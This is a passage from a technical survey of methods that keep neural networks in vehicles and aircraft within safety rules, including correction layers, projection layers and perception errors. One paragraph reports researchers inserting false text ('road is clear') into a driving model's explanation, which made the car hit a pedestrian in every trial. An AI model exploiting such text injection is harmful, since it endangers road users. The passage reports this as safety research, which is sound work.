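None of these results would be acceptable for a real aircraft. They suggest that the conformal shield prevented failures mainly by stopping nearly everything. Scarbro and Mangal attribute this to the shield ignoring earlier images and the relative likelihood of the states in the set. Being stuck is less of a problem at a traffic light because the car can usually stop, but a car that stops at every doubtful light obstructs traffic and may get hit from behind.

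The guarantee assumes that calibration and deployment data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. The shield can break this condition by changing the aircraft's actions, and with them the positions from which the camera records images. For this reason, Scarbro and colleagues do not prove that the shielded aircraft is safe. They suggest collecting new calibration data with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating, but leave this to future work. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish this problem from changes in the images themselves, such as fog, which can make the network err more often even when the aircraft is in a familiar position.

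Taylor and colleagues measured a change of this second kind on road images. They used a related conformal method to choose a detection threshold that should miss at most 20% of objects on average. When they calibrated it on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Calibrating separately for night scenes brought the rate back to 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Lowering the threshold also cannot recover every object, because the detector never found 11% to 18% of them. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that object detectors provide no explicit measure of uncertainty for areas where they detect nothing. If a detector never marks a traffic light, there is no score from which to build a set of colours.

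### When a model detects a hazard but does not brake

A true symbol is useful only if it affects the driving. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (October 2026), Cercola, Luo and colleagues tested whether it does in Alpamayo 1.5. The model takes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation, and generates a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. They built pairs of scenes in the CARLA simulator that differed only in whether there was a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. Their main measure, intrusion, was the share of planned trajectories in which the car's outline would overlap the obstacle.

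The intrusion rate was 58.1% at one group of six sites and 65.0% at six new sites with different layouts and appearances. The model's inner layers contained the information it needed, since a linear classifier on those layers could tell scenes with an obstacle from empty ones almost perfectly. Yet every matched scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away produced intrusions. Most of the trajectories at 8 metres included braking, but it came too late.

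The car's recent speed largely determined the plan. In 120 real recordings, removing the motion history changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Swapping the written explanation had the smallest effect. In another test, turning a stopped vehicle sideways raised the share of explanations that called for a stop from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

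The problem remained when the model could replan as it approached. In 24 reconstructions of real drives, the car had to brake to avoid a vehicle that stopped ahead, and it hit the vehicle in 13 of them. Another driving model, Senna, chose to slow or stop in 12% of scenes whether or not there was an obstacle, even though it often described the stopped vehicle.

Cercola and colleagues then gave the hazard a direct effect on the plan without changing any weights. Alpamayo generates a trajectory by refining random noise in small steps. At each step, they added a correction that pushes the trajectory away from passing a safe stopping point, computed from the obstacle's distance and length. The correction is a penalty, so it is weaker than a hard constraint. They kept the correction the same and varied only the source of the hazard information.

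| Source of hazard information | Intrusion at new sites |
|---|---|
| No correction | 65.0% |
| Summary of the wide camera view | 28.6% |
| Summary of the wide and telephoto views | 18.5% |
| Readout that keeps positions in the wide view | 11.7% |
| Exact position and size from the simulator | 6.0% |

With exact information, intrusion at the original sites fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. In all the remaining cases there, the obstacle was only 8 metres away, where some vehicles left no room to stop. In the 24 reconstructed drives, exact information and an always-active correction reduced collisions from 13 to zero.

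The correction was the same in both cases, so the gap between 6.0% and 28.6% comes from imperfect symbols. The summary used averages and similar statistics over the whole image, which discarded the positions of objects. At new sites it overestimated short distances, so the correction often failed to activate when it was needed. A small network that kept the positions reduced the average distance error from 3.28 to 2.21 metres. Underestimating distances also causes problems. At the original sites, the summary of the wide view cut intrusion to 13.4%, but it also shortened the planned distance on empty roads by 4.63 metres.

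A designer might instead try to apply a rule through the model's written explanation. Nguyen and colleagues found that this text influences Alpamayo 1.5's driving. When they inserted a statement that a car was ahead on an empty road, each two-second plan became only 0.39 metres shorter, but repeating the statement at every step left the car 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been after 5.9 seconds. This may explain why Cercola and colleagues found so little effect on single plans. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted "road is clear" with a real pedestrian near the kerb, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. The same text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Because the text's influence depends on the scene, inserting text is a poor way to enforce a rule.

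The automatic correction failed when the appearance of the scenes changed more strongly. Cercola and colleagues fitted the readouts to CARLA images and applied them unchanged to reconstructions of real drives. The readouts could no longer distinguish drives with a hazard from drives without one, and their distance estimates were too unspecific to trigger braking reliably. Refitting them on the new images improved both detection and distance estimates. However, they still distinguished vehicles from empty road more easily than stopped vehicles from vehicles driving ahead, so they could not reliably indicate when the car needed to brake.

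## Output layers that correct inconsistent labels

A correcting layer changes a network's labels when they break a rule. Checking the labels is easy, but choosing a correction is harder because most violations can be corrected in several ways. For example, if a network labels a traffic light as both red and green, deleting either label satisfies the rule, but deleting "red" is dangerous if the light is red.

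### Penalties and corrections on real driving videos

Giunchiglia and colleagues compared corrections with soft constraints on ROAD-R, the dataset for which they wrote their 243 clauses. ROAD-R has 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. Every box around a road user or traffic light has labels from a list of 41: ten kinds of agent (such as pedestrian or bus), 19 actions (including the three colours of a traffic light) and 12 locations. Of the clauses, 214 each forbid a pair of labels, such as red and green. Another 27 link a label to one or more others, for example by requiring anything overtaking to be a vehicle or a cyclist. The last two require every box to have an agent label and every agent except a traffic light to have a location. The clauses permit about five million of the roughly two trillion possible combinations of labels.

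Six detectors were trained, which differed in how they combine information from successive frames. Every label whose score exceeded a threshold was accepted. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of each detector's predictions broke at least one rule.

Much of this figure probably comes from predictions with too few labels. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two rules, the ones that require an agent and a location, and most of the detectors' predictions broke roughly two. The share of rule-breaking predictions was also lowest at a threshold of 0.1 and reached 99% at 0.9. Raising the threshold only removes labels, so it cannot create a new clash between two of them, and the increase must come from missing labels. Giunchiglia and colleagues do not publish a rate for each rule, so the exact split between missing and contradictory labels is unknown. All six detectors did contradict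 themselves in some cases by reporting a light as both red and green.

The soft constraint was a penalty based on fuzzy logic. In one version, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, the truth value of an "or" is the sum of the truth values of its parts, up to a maximum of 1. With red at 77% and green at 57%, "not red or not green" has a truth value of 0.23 + 0.43 = 0.66, so the penalty is 1 − 0.66 = 0.34. The experiments covered three versions of fuzzy logic and three weights for the penalty. The best version for each detector raised its accuracy, but none significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule.

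One reason may be that the penalty and the threshold measure different things. If each of the ten agent labels scores 0.1, their truth values add up to 1, so the penalty for the rule that a box needs an agent is zero, even though no agent label passes a threshold of 0.5.

A MaxSAT solver, a program that looks for the way to satisfy a set of clauses with the smallest total penalty, enforced the hard constraint by correcting the predictions. The designer marks the 243 rules as compulsory and sets a penalty for changing each label. The solver then returns the permitted combination of labels with the lowest total penalty. No known algorithm solves every problem of this kind quickly, but with 41 labels the solver took about a millisecond at most. The corrected predictions broke no rules.

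### Why the smallest change is not the best one

The obvious choice is a penalty of 1 for changing any label, which makes the solver change as few labels as possible. This lowered the accuracy of all six detectors. Giunchiglia and colleagues measured accuracy by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector gives true labels higher scores than false ones. Accuracy fell by 0.16 to 0.40 points when a predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least half.

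Minimising the number of changes ignores how likely each label is to be right. If red is at 77% and green is at 57%, deleting either colour is one change, so the solver may delete the more probable one. The smallest repair also adds a traffic light wherever the detector found nothing. In the published list of rules, a traffic-light label is the only one that can repair an empty prediction in one step, because a traffic light needs neither a location nor an action, while a pedestrian or a car needs both.

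Giunchiglia and colleagues then set the penalty for changing a label to the detector's average precision on that label. This makes the solver more likely to change labels that the detector often gets wrong, where a bad repair does less additional damage. A variant also multiplies the penalty by the network's confidence in its decision. If the detector has an average precision of 0.5 on both colours, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.77 = 0.39 for deleting red and 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.29 for deleting green, so the solver deletes green and keeps red. Neither version lowered the accuracy of any detector, although the largest gain was only 0.18 points.

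The detector with the best final result, RCGRU, scored as follows.

| Version of RCGRU | Accuracy | Obeys every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.78 | No |
| Fewest labels changed | 30.56 | Yes |
| Changes weighted by reliability | 30.78 | Yes |
| Penalty in training | 31.78 | No |
| Penalty and weighted changes | 31.81 | Yes |

Almost all of the gain came from the penalty, but only the correction guaranteed that the outputs followed the rules. A designer who needs both the gain and the guarantee should combine the penalty with the weighted correction, which did not reduce accuracy.

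### Reordering the scores

The self-correcting layer of Leino and colleagues enforces rules of the form P ⇒ Q about the ranking of scores. It does this in four steps, without a general solver.

1. Check which conditions P hold for the current input, and whether the scores satisfy the matching requirements Q. If they do, return the scores unchanged.
2. Find an ordering that can satisfy the requirements. The layer expands them into alternatives, each of which is a list of comparisons such as y₂ < y₀. It draws an arrow from the higher label to the lower one in every comparison. An alternative is impossible only if the arrows form a loop. The layer tries alternatives that keep the network's top label on top before it tries any others.
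3. Sort the labels into an order that follows the arrows, with the network's top label first if the arrows allow it.
4. Permute the scores. The layer gives the network's highest score to the first label in the new order, the next highest to the second, and so on.

Their example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks score five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. One rule requires that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Suppose the rule applies and the network outputs

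[100, 900, 300, 140, 500]

"Clear of conflict" has 100, the lowest score, so the output breaks the rule. The layer can repair it by placing any other label below "clear of conflict". In the example it chooses weak right, which gives the comparison y₂ < y₀. A suitable order is then weak left, strong right, clear of conflict, weak right, strong left. The sorted scores are 900, 500, 300, 140 and 100. Assigning them in this order gives

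[300, 900, 140, 100, 500]

"Clear of conflict" now has 300, and weak left is still the top advice. The layer changed more than necessary, since swapping 100 and 140 would also have satisfied the rule. It is guaranteed to preserve the top label, but it preserves the rest of the original order only on a best-effort basis.

If the rules permit at least one ordering that keeps the network's top label on top, the corrected output keeps it there. Leino and colleagues call this property transparency. The layer therefore cannot turn a correct top label into a wrong one, provided the rules always permit the correct label. If the rules forbid the correct label, the layer follows them even when the network was right.

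The layer abstains if and only if no ordering satisfies all the rules that apply to the input. An aircraft in flight still needs advice when the layer abstains, so the designer should either prove in advance that the rules never conflict or provide a fallback.

The ranking below the top label matters in ACAS Xu because the system is never certain where the other aircraft is. For each possible piece of advice, it multiplies the score in each situation by the probability of that situation and adds up the results. It then gives the advice with the highest total. The layer guarantees that the scores in each situation obey the rule, but not that the totals do. Suppose two situations are equally likely, and "clear of conflict" must not come top in either. The scores for clear, left and right are 9, 10 and 0 in one situation and 9, 0 and 10 in the other. Both sets of scores obey the rule, but the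 weighted totals are 9, 5 and 5, so the system advises "clear of conflict".

### What the aircraft results measure

ACAS Xu uses 45 networks, and earlier researchers had found that 36 of them could violate at least one safety rule. With the self-correcting layer, all 36 satisfied every rule that fits the ranking format. Leino and colleagues compared this with ART, a method that retrains a network until a penalty for breaking the rules reaches zero. ART also made all 36 safe, but their average accuracy fell to 94.4%, compared with 100% for the networks with the layer.

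That 100% measures agreement with the original networks, not whether the advice was right. The original training data was not public, so the test used 5,000 random inputs per network, labelled with the original network's own output. The original networks therefore scored 100% by definition, and the corrected ones matched them because none of the test inputs required the layer to change the top advice to satisfy the rules. The test shows that the layer keeps the original top advice when the rules allow it, but not how good the advice is when the layer has to replace it.

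The layer added only 0.26 milliseconds per input on ACAS Xu and 0.82 milliseconds on ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 24 million weights. The extra time depends mainly on the number of labels and hardly at all on the size of the network. On ResNet-50, the rule required the five highest-scoring classes to belong to the same group, such as trees. The original network broke this rule on about 98% of images, and the layer removed every violation without changing any top label.

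Applying the method to a camera is harder than these results suggest. In ACAS Xu, the condition P compares measured quantities, such as distance, angles and speeds, with fixed limits. A camera network receives pixels, and nobody can write such a test for pixels. The ResNet-50 rules avoid the problem because their condition depends on the network's own top label. The traffic-light condition, "within 50 metres of a junction with a light", works because the distance comes from a map. If the map is out of date and the light has been removed, the layer will replace a correct "no light" with a colour.

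### If-then rules and separate branches

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, build the correction out of if-then rules. They call the result a coherent-by-construction network. For the rule "if red, then traffic light", the final layer computes

traffic light = max(traffic light, red)

If the network gives "traffic light" 0.4 and "red" 0.7, the output for "traffic light" becomes 0.7. "Traffic light" then passes any threshold that "red" passes. The MaxSAT repair moves a score just past one chosen threshold, so the labels may still be inconsistent at another.

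The "if" part can also contain labels that are absent, as in "if there is a traffic light and it is neither green nor amber, then it is red". As a clause, this is

¬TrafficLight ∨ Red ∨ Amber ∨ Green

The rule "if it is neither red nor amber, then it is green" translates into the same clause as the first rule. But when the network finds a traffic light and no colour, the first rule adds red and the second adds green. The designer has to choose one, because Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz exclude sets of rules in which labels depend on each other's absence in a circle. Using both rules would allow two equally good answers. Logically equivalent rules can therefore differ greatly in safety when a layer uses them to correct labels.

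With this restriction, the layer finds the unique smallest set of labels to add, in time proportional to the number of rules. It never removes a label, so it cannot enforce rules that forbid a pair of labels, such as "not both red and green". ROAD-R has 214 rules of this kind.

*MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) divides a rule into cases and gives each case its own branch of the output layer. Each branch transforms the network's raw output x to satisfy its case, and the network learns which branch to use. This suits the rule that a car at an amber light should stop either before the line or beyond the junction. Let s be the stopping position in metres past the line, let the junction be 20 metres long, and let g be a function that is never negative. One branch outputs s = −g(x) and the other outputs s = 20 + g(x), so the car's planned stopping position is outside the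 junction whichever branch the network selects.

The method was tested on photographs from 100 classes, which were divided into 20 groups. The rule required one group to receive nearly all of the probability, even if that probability was spread among the classes within the group.

| Method | Rule satisfied | Correct group | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 83.8% | 84.0% | 75.0% |
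| Penalty in training | 85.8% | 84.3% | 75.3% |
| MultiplexNet | 100% | 85.4% | 74.4% |

As on ROAD-R, the penalty did little to make the model follow the rule. MultiplexNet guaranteed that its outputs followed the rule, and it identified the group slightly more often but the exact class slightly less often.

MultiplexNet's main weakness is the number of branches. A rule made of 20 independent choices of the form "A or B" expands into 2²⁰ branches, or more than a million. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) adds that MultiplexNet can only enforce rules that are the same for every input, so it could not apply the map-based rule about junctions, which the self-correcting layer handles easily.

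### Layers for any logical rule

*CCN+* (Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) extended coherent-by-construction networks to every rule that propositional logic can express, including rules that forbid a pair of labels. The *PiShield* package includes such layers, which a designer can attach to a finished network, even without access to its weights, or include during training. On ROAD-R, training with the layer raised accuracy from 28.8 to 30.3.

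A different approach works on the probabilities of whole combinations of labels. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) describes Semantic Probabilistic Layers, which give every forbidden combination a probability of zero. Suppose the network gives red a probability of 77% and green 57%, and treats them as independent. The probabilities are then 44% for both colours, 33% for red alone, 13% for green alone and 10% for neither. The layer sets "both" to zero and rescales the rest to total 100%, which gives 59% for red alone, 23% for green alone and 18% for neither. This method uses all the network's probabilities, but it needs a compact representation of every permitted combination, and that representation can become too large.

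*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) addresses this problem of size. Its layer treats "colour" as one variable with several possible values and processes the variables one at a time, in an order that the designer chooses. For each variable, it selects the most probable value that the rules permit, given the values it has already fixed. It then adjusts the probabilities so that the selected value has the highest one. Before the layer is used, a program derives extra rules from the original ones so that an early choice can never leave a later variable without a permitted value.

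The order in which the layer processes variables is a safety decision, because it can determine which label the layer changes. For example, the cars' light at a pedestrian crossing must be red whenever the pedestrian signal shows "walk". Here, the network gives "walk" 60% and "wait" 40%, and for the cars' light it gives green 50%, red 30% and amber 20%. The most probable values, "walk" and green, break the rule. If the layer processes the pedestrian signal first, it keeps "walk" and must select red, which it does by moving red and green to their average of 40%, with red slightly ahead. If it processes the cars' light first, it keeps green and must change the pedestrian signal to "wait". Both results are consistent, but if people are crossing, the second is wrong about both signals and may lead the car to drive at them.

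Konathala and colleagues tested the layer on puzzles rather than driving. One task was to find paths across maps from the video game Warcraft. On 30-by-30 grids, other methods that guarantee the rules hold ran out of time, and approximate methods produced valid paths in less than 7% of cases. CASPER produced a valid path every time. In Sudoku, 66% of its boards were correct, compared with 25% for the best other method that could handle the problem's size. The other 34% of CASPER's boards were valid but wrong, since the layer guarantees that the rules hold.

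*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) compares several methods on artificial tasks with randomly generated rules. The tasks differ in the number of clauses per label. A prediction counts as correct only if every label is right. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a network that ignores the rules.

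| Method | 2 clauses per label | 3 clauses per label | 4 clauses per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCN+ | +1.0 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| MaxSAT repair with the fewest changes | +3.9 | +2.9 | +1.6 |
| Network that predicts labels in sequence | +7.5 | +6.2 | +3.1 |

The smallest repair succeeded here but lowered accuracy every time in ROAD-R, probably because the results were measured differently. Every true answer in these tasks obeys the rules, so a prediction that breaks a rule must contain an error. If only fully correct predictions count, repairing it cannot make the result worse. Average precision scores each label separately, so a repair that deletes a true label lowers the score. Driving also requires individual labels to be right, so the ROAD-R result is the better guide for it.

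The most accurate method was not given the rules. It predicts the labels one at a time, using earlier labels to help predict later ones, and it learned from the examples which combinations occur. It broke the rules in at most about 1% of predictions in these three settings, compared with 4% to 10% for the ordinary network, but it does not guarantee that every prediction follows them. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding the MaxSAT repair to this method, which seems sensible because the solver would rarely need to change anything.

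### When a consistent label is false

Suppose a traffic light is red, but low sun shines on the lens. The network gives green 60% and red 30%, and the software accepts labels above 50%, so it accepts only green. That breaks no rule, so a correcting layer passes the label on unchanged, and the car receives a consistent but wrong description of the light.

Consistency rules also cannot detect a network that systematically confuses two labels. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, study this problem in networks that learn symbols from rules instead of direct labels. In one example, a network has to recognise the digits 0 to 3, and the rules require two particular pairs of digits to each add up to 3. Eight assignments of digits satisfy these rules, but only one is right. Giving the network the label of one digit also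 settles the other digit in its pair, but the remaining pair can still be swapped, which leaves two assignments.

The rules for traffic-light colours have the same weakness. Swapping "red" and "green" throughout the 243 ROAD-R rules leaves the list unchanged, so a network that always mistook red lights for green and green for red could obey every rule. The rules don't prevent this, but training on correctly labelled images makes such a complete swap unlikely.

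An output layer that corrects inconsistent labels can delete the right one. Suppose the light is red, but the network assigns 70% confidence to green and 60% to red. If the detector is equally reliable on both colours, a correction weighted by confidence deletes red. The controller then receives an ordinary "green", without the contradiction that was a sign of a problem with the image.

Two simple measures can reduce this danger. The layer can flag each correction, so that a state machine treats the colour as unknown and the car keeps waiting. The designer can also weight the penalty for each change by the harm a mistake would cause. If missing a red light is as bad as 99 needless stops, multiplying the penalty for deleting "red" by 99 makes the solver delete "green" in almost every clash, though the car will then sometimes stop at a green light. Neither measure helps when the network outputs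 only "green", because there is no contradiction to correct.

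## Layers that keep numerical outputs within limits

Numerical outputs are easier to correct than labels because a projection layer can usually move a forbidden value to a single nearest permitted one. A vertex layer's outputs need no correction because the layer can only produce permitted values.

Both layers need a limit. The formula used so far for the car at the junction, √(2ad), assumes that the brakes act immediately. If they act after a delay t, the car first travels vt metres at full speed, so it can stop before the line only if

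vt + v²/2a ≤ d

Solving for v gives the highest permitted speed:

v_max = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With braking at 6 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.5 seconds and a reported distance of 30 metres, the limit is √369 − 3 = 16.2 metres per second, or 58 km/h.

### Moving an output to the nearest permitted point

A network often outputs several numbers at once. Let y be the list of outputs, and let Ay ≤ b be the limits, where each row is one linear inequality. A projection layer returns the point ŷ that satisfies every row and lies closest to y. For a single inequality c·y ≤ b, there is a formula:

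ŷ = y − c · max(0, c·y − b) / ‖c‖²

Here max(0, c·y − b) is the amount by which the output exceeds the limit, and ‖c‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in c. An output within the limit does not change. For a single speed, the formula reduces to the smaller of v and v_max.

Suppose the network outputs two recommended speeds, v₁ for now and v₂ for one second later, and the car can slow down by at most 6 metres per second in that time. The speeds must then satisfy v₁ − v₂ ≤ 6. Speeds of 15 and 4 differ by 11, which exceeds the limit by 5. The formula splits the correction equally between them, which gives 12.5 and 6.5.

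Adding the limit v₂ ≤ 5 means lowering v₂ from 6.5 to 5, which breaks the other limit again because 12.5 − 5 is 7.5. Alternating the two corrections lowers v₁ to 11.75, then 11.375, and so on. The values approach v₁ = 11 and v₂ = 5, the nearest point that satisfies both limits, but never reach it.

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, replace the repetition with a formula for several limits. If l and u are the lower and upper limits on Ay, the layer outputs

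ŷ = y + A⁺ [max(0, l − Ay) − max(0, Ay − u)]

where A⁺, the pseudoinverse of A, converts a desired change in Ay into a change in y. The formula moves every broken limit exactly to its boundary and leaves the values of the other rows unchanged. In the example it gives 10 and 4. This is further from the original output than 11 and 5, but it satisfies both limits, and both speeds are lower.

The formula works only if the rows of A are independent, so A cannot have more rows than there are outputs. With two speeds as outputs, for example, v₁ ≤ 16.2 could not be added as a third row. Within this restriction, Min and Azizan prove that if ordinary networks can approximate a function that obeys the limits, networks with the layer can too.

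### Averaging the corners of the permitted region

Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, introduced a vertex layer under the name ConstraintNet. It requires the corners k₁ to k_M of the permitted region. The network produces one logit for each corner, the softmax turns the logits into weights p₁ to p_M, and the layer outputs the weighted average:

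ŷ = p₁k₁ + p₂k₂ + … + p_M k_M

The weights are positive and sum to one, so a weighted average of points in a convex region always stays inside that region, whatever the logits are. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Control-Affine Systems with Vertex Networks* (2020) presented the same construction for controllers in the same month.

For the advisory speed, the corners are 0 and 16.2, so weights of 30% and 70% give 11.3 metres per second. The same weights would give a different speed if the limit changed, so ConstraintNet also feeds the limits into the network, which can learn to adjust the weights.

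The softmax never gives a corner a weight of exactly 100%, so the output can approach a corner but not reach it. With 99% of the weight on the zero corner, the layer still outputs 0.16 metres per second. If the car has to stand still, the designer can set both corners to zero.

A region can also have too many corners. Twenty speeds, each with a lower and an upper limit, give only 40 inequalities but more than a million corners. If the limits on the speeds are independent, a separate two-corner layer for each speed solves the problem. For limits that link the outputs, *Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning* (2024) describes a layer that uses the inequalities directly. Its computation grows with the number of inequalities times the number of outputs, but it requires one point inside the region to be known in advance.

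### ConstraintNet on faces and on the road

Brosowsky's *Constrained Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Environments* compares ConstraintNet with a projection layer and with an ordinary network. Each network had to locate the nose and both eyes in 19,961 test photographs. One set of limits kept the three points inside a box around the face. A stricter set also required the eyes to be above the nose and the left eye to be left of the right eye. The table gives the squared error in pixels, summed over the six coordinates, and the time for all the photographs with the stricter limits.

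| Network | Error, box only | Error, box and positions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 17.4 | 17.4 | 33 s |
| Projection layer | 12.0 | 10.4 | 68 s |
| ConstraintNet | 11.2 | 9.7 | 34 s |

The comparison with the ordinary network is not quite fair, because the boxes showed the constrained networks roughly where the correct points were. Brosowsky generated each box by taking the smallest rectangle around those points and extending every side by 20 to 60 pixels. Both constrained networks received the same boxes, and ConstraintNet was slightly more accurate than the network with the projection layer and took half the time. The projection layer was slow because it ran a general-purpose solver for every image.

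A limit can also be wrong for a particular image. When Brosowsky rotated a portrait by 70 degrees, the left eye ended up below the tip of the nose. ConstraintNet still placed the eye above the nose tip, as the rule required.

In the road test, a network controlled a car's acceleration in a simulator, with the goal of keeping it two seconds behind the vehicle in front. The upper limit on acceleration came from a worst case in which the vehicle in front brakes at 8 m/s², while the car behind accelerates at 3 m/s² for half a second before reacting and then brakes at 7 m/s². If both travel at 20 m/s, the car behind needs a gap of 18.4 metres. At smaller gaps the layer forces full braking, and at larger gaps the limit gradually rises.

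Brosowsky trained each kind of network six times, for the equivalent of 28 hours of driving, then tested each one in 100 runs of up to five minutes.

| Network | Average error in the gap | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1.29 s | 7% |
| Clipping after the network | 0.52 s | 0% |
| Projection layer | 0.82 s | 0% |
| ConstraintNet | 0.52 s | 0% |

For a single number, projection is the same as clipping, so those two versions differ only in how the correction is handled during training. Clipping the output after the network prevented crashes and kept the gap as well as ConstraintNet did, but ConstraintNet learned faster. Safety therefore came from the limits and depended little on the type of layer.

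The simulator also gave the controller the exact distance and speeds, and vehicles that cut in always appeared beyond the minimum safe gap. The absence of crashes confirms that the calculation was right, but it doesn't show how the controller would perform with perception errors.

### Faster projections, and what happens when they stop early

Min and Azizan tested HardNet on a simulated vehicle that had to steer around two obstacles. They scored each method on the vehicle's distance from its goal and the control effort, with lower scores being better. HardNet stayed within every safety limit and scored 519, while a standard method that corrects a fixed controller at each step scored 948. A network trained with a penalty scored 480 but broke the limits. HardNet took 2.7 milliseconds to run on the test set, compared with 0.2 for the ordinary network and 579 for the standard method.

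In another experiment, networks learned to solve optimisation problems with 100 outputs, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. HardNet satisfied all the constraints and came within about 1.3% of a conventional solver's result. It took 7 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the solver.

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) removes the restriction on the number of rows. Its layer, Π-net, accepts convex regions in general, including curved ones such as the braking limit. The layer splits the constraints into a set of equations and a set of simple ranges, both easy to project onto. It then projects onto each set in turn, much like the repeated corrections to the two speeds, but with an adjustment that leads to the nearest permitted point.

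Π-net stops after a fixed number of rounds. Its last step always makes the output satisfy the equations, apart from rounding errors, but the output may still break an inequality slightly. In the example with two speeds, stopping at 11.375 and 5 would leave a difference of 6.375, above the limit of 6. More rounds make the error as small as the designer wants, but take longer.

Grontas and colleagues accept violations of up to 0.001. In a small control task, all 1,000 test outputs stayed within this tolerance. For the car, exceeding the speed limit by 0.001 metres per second adds a harmless 3 millimetres or so to the stopping distance, but a much larger violation after too few rounds would be harmful. A designer can guard against this by tightening each limit by the tolerance, checking the final output and braking if the check fails.

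The running time depends on the size of the problem. On problems with 1,000 outputs, 1,000 constraints and an objective that included sine waves, Π-net took 6.3 milliseconds on a graphics card, while a conventional solver took 10 seconds. With 100 outputs and a simple quadratic objective, the solver was faster, taking 1.9 milliseconds while Π-net took 5.5. Clipping the output is enough to enforce a single speed limit, without Π-net or a solver.

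### Regions with gaps and regions with nothing in them

All the layers described so far require a convex region. The permitted stopping positions at an amber light are either before the line or beyond the junction, so they do not form a convex region, and a vertex layer that averages the endpoints of these ranges can produce a position inside the junction. Brosowsky suggests dividing such a region into convex pieces, making a prediction in each and choosing the one the network is most confident in, but does not test this.

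*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) also divides the region into pieces. A second network estimates the distance from the output to each piece, and the layer projects the output onto the piece that seems closest. If the estimate is wrong, the output lands in a more distant piece but still obeys the rule. Chung and Kousik tested the method on a simple moving object whose acceleration the network controls, and the object stayed safe from every starting point in the verified region. At an amber light, however, a wrong choice of piece could send the car across the junction when it should have stopped.

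Sometimes no permitted value exists. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second when it first detects the red light, 30 metres away. After a tenth of a second of braking, its speed is still 19.4 metres per second, but the limit for stopping is 16.2. If a designer gives the layer 19.4 as the lowest speed the car can reach and 16.2 as the highest speed allowed, the permitted region is empty.

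Min and Azizan assume that the limits always allow at least one value, as do Grontas and colleagues, while Chung and Kousik require at least one piece to contain a permitted value. If the assumption fails, the output may satisfy none of the limits. For example, suppose the network outputs 18 when the lower limit is 19.4 and the upper limit is 16.2. HardNet's formula gives 18 + 1.4 − 1.8 = 17.6, which breaks both limits. A vertex layer would average 19.4 and 16.2 and also break both. Neither result shows that the limits conflict, so the designer has to check for an empty region separately.

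Brosowsky handles one such conflict by ranking the limits. Normally the controller may not brake harder than 3.5 to 5 metres per second squared, depending on speed. When keeping a safe gap requires harder braking, the safety limit replaces this one. Ranking cannot help the car at the junction, because it needs 43 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. With only 30 metres left, it crosses the line at 12.6 metres per second. To prevent this, the system has to detect the light at least 43 metres away or slow the car beforehand.

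### When the limit comes from a wrong distance

Brosowsky and colleagues allow the limits to come from a human expert, a set of rules or a second neural network. For the car, the limit comes from the perceived distance to the stop line.

Suppose the network reports 30 metres but the line is only 25 metres away. The car obeys the layer exactly and travels at 16.2 metres per second. It covers 8.1 metres during the delay, which leaves 16.9 metres for braking. Its speed at the line is then

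√(16.2² − 2 × 6 × 16.9) ≈ 7.7 metres per second

or 28 km/h. If the car starts from the limit and begins braking before the line, the result depends only on the braking rate and the overestimate e, because the formula simplifies to √(2ae). Even an error of one metre means crossing the line at 3.5 metres per second. A correct estimate in the next frame would help only if the car could brake harder than the layer assumed, at about 7.8 metres per second squared.

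The braking rate is an estimate too. If a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car crosses the line at 9.4 metres per second even when the distance estimate is right.

A projection layer can introduce an error in the distance. If the network outputs a speed of 20 and a distance of 30, and the layer may change both, the nearest permitted point is a speed of 16.5 and a distance of 31.1. The layer has satisfied the rule partly by increasing the estimated distance to the stop line by about a metre. The designer should therefore treat the distance as a fixed input and let the layer change only the speed.

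Subtracting a margin from the reported distance protects against overestimates. The table shows the effect of different margins for a reported distance of 30 metres, with speeds in metres per second.

| Margin | Highest permitted speed | Speed at the line if it is 25 m away | Speed at the line if it is 20 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| 2 m | 15.6 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| 5 m | 14.6 | 0 | 7.7 |
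| 10 m | 12.8 | 0 | 0 |

A margin of 5 metres covers errors of up to 5 metres and lowers the permitted speed by 10%. Doubling the margin covers errors of up to 10 metres but lowers the speed by 21%. With either margin, the car also stops 5 or 10 metres too early when the estimate is right.

If the errors grow with distance, a proportional margin is less restrictive than a fixed one. When estimates are at most 20% too long, the layer can divide them by 1.2. This takes 5 metres off an estimate of 30 metres but only 1 metre off an estimate of 6 metres, so the car can still stop close to the line.

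## State machines as network layers

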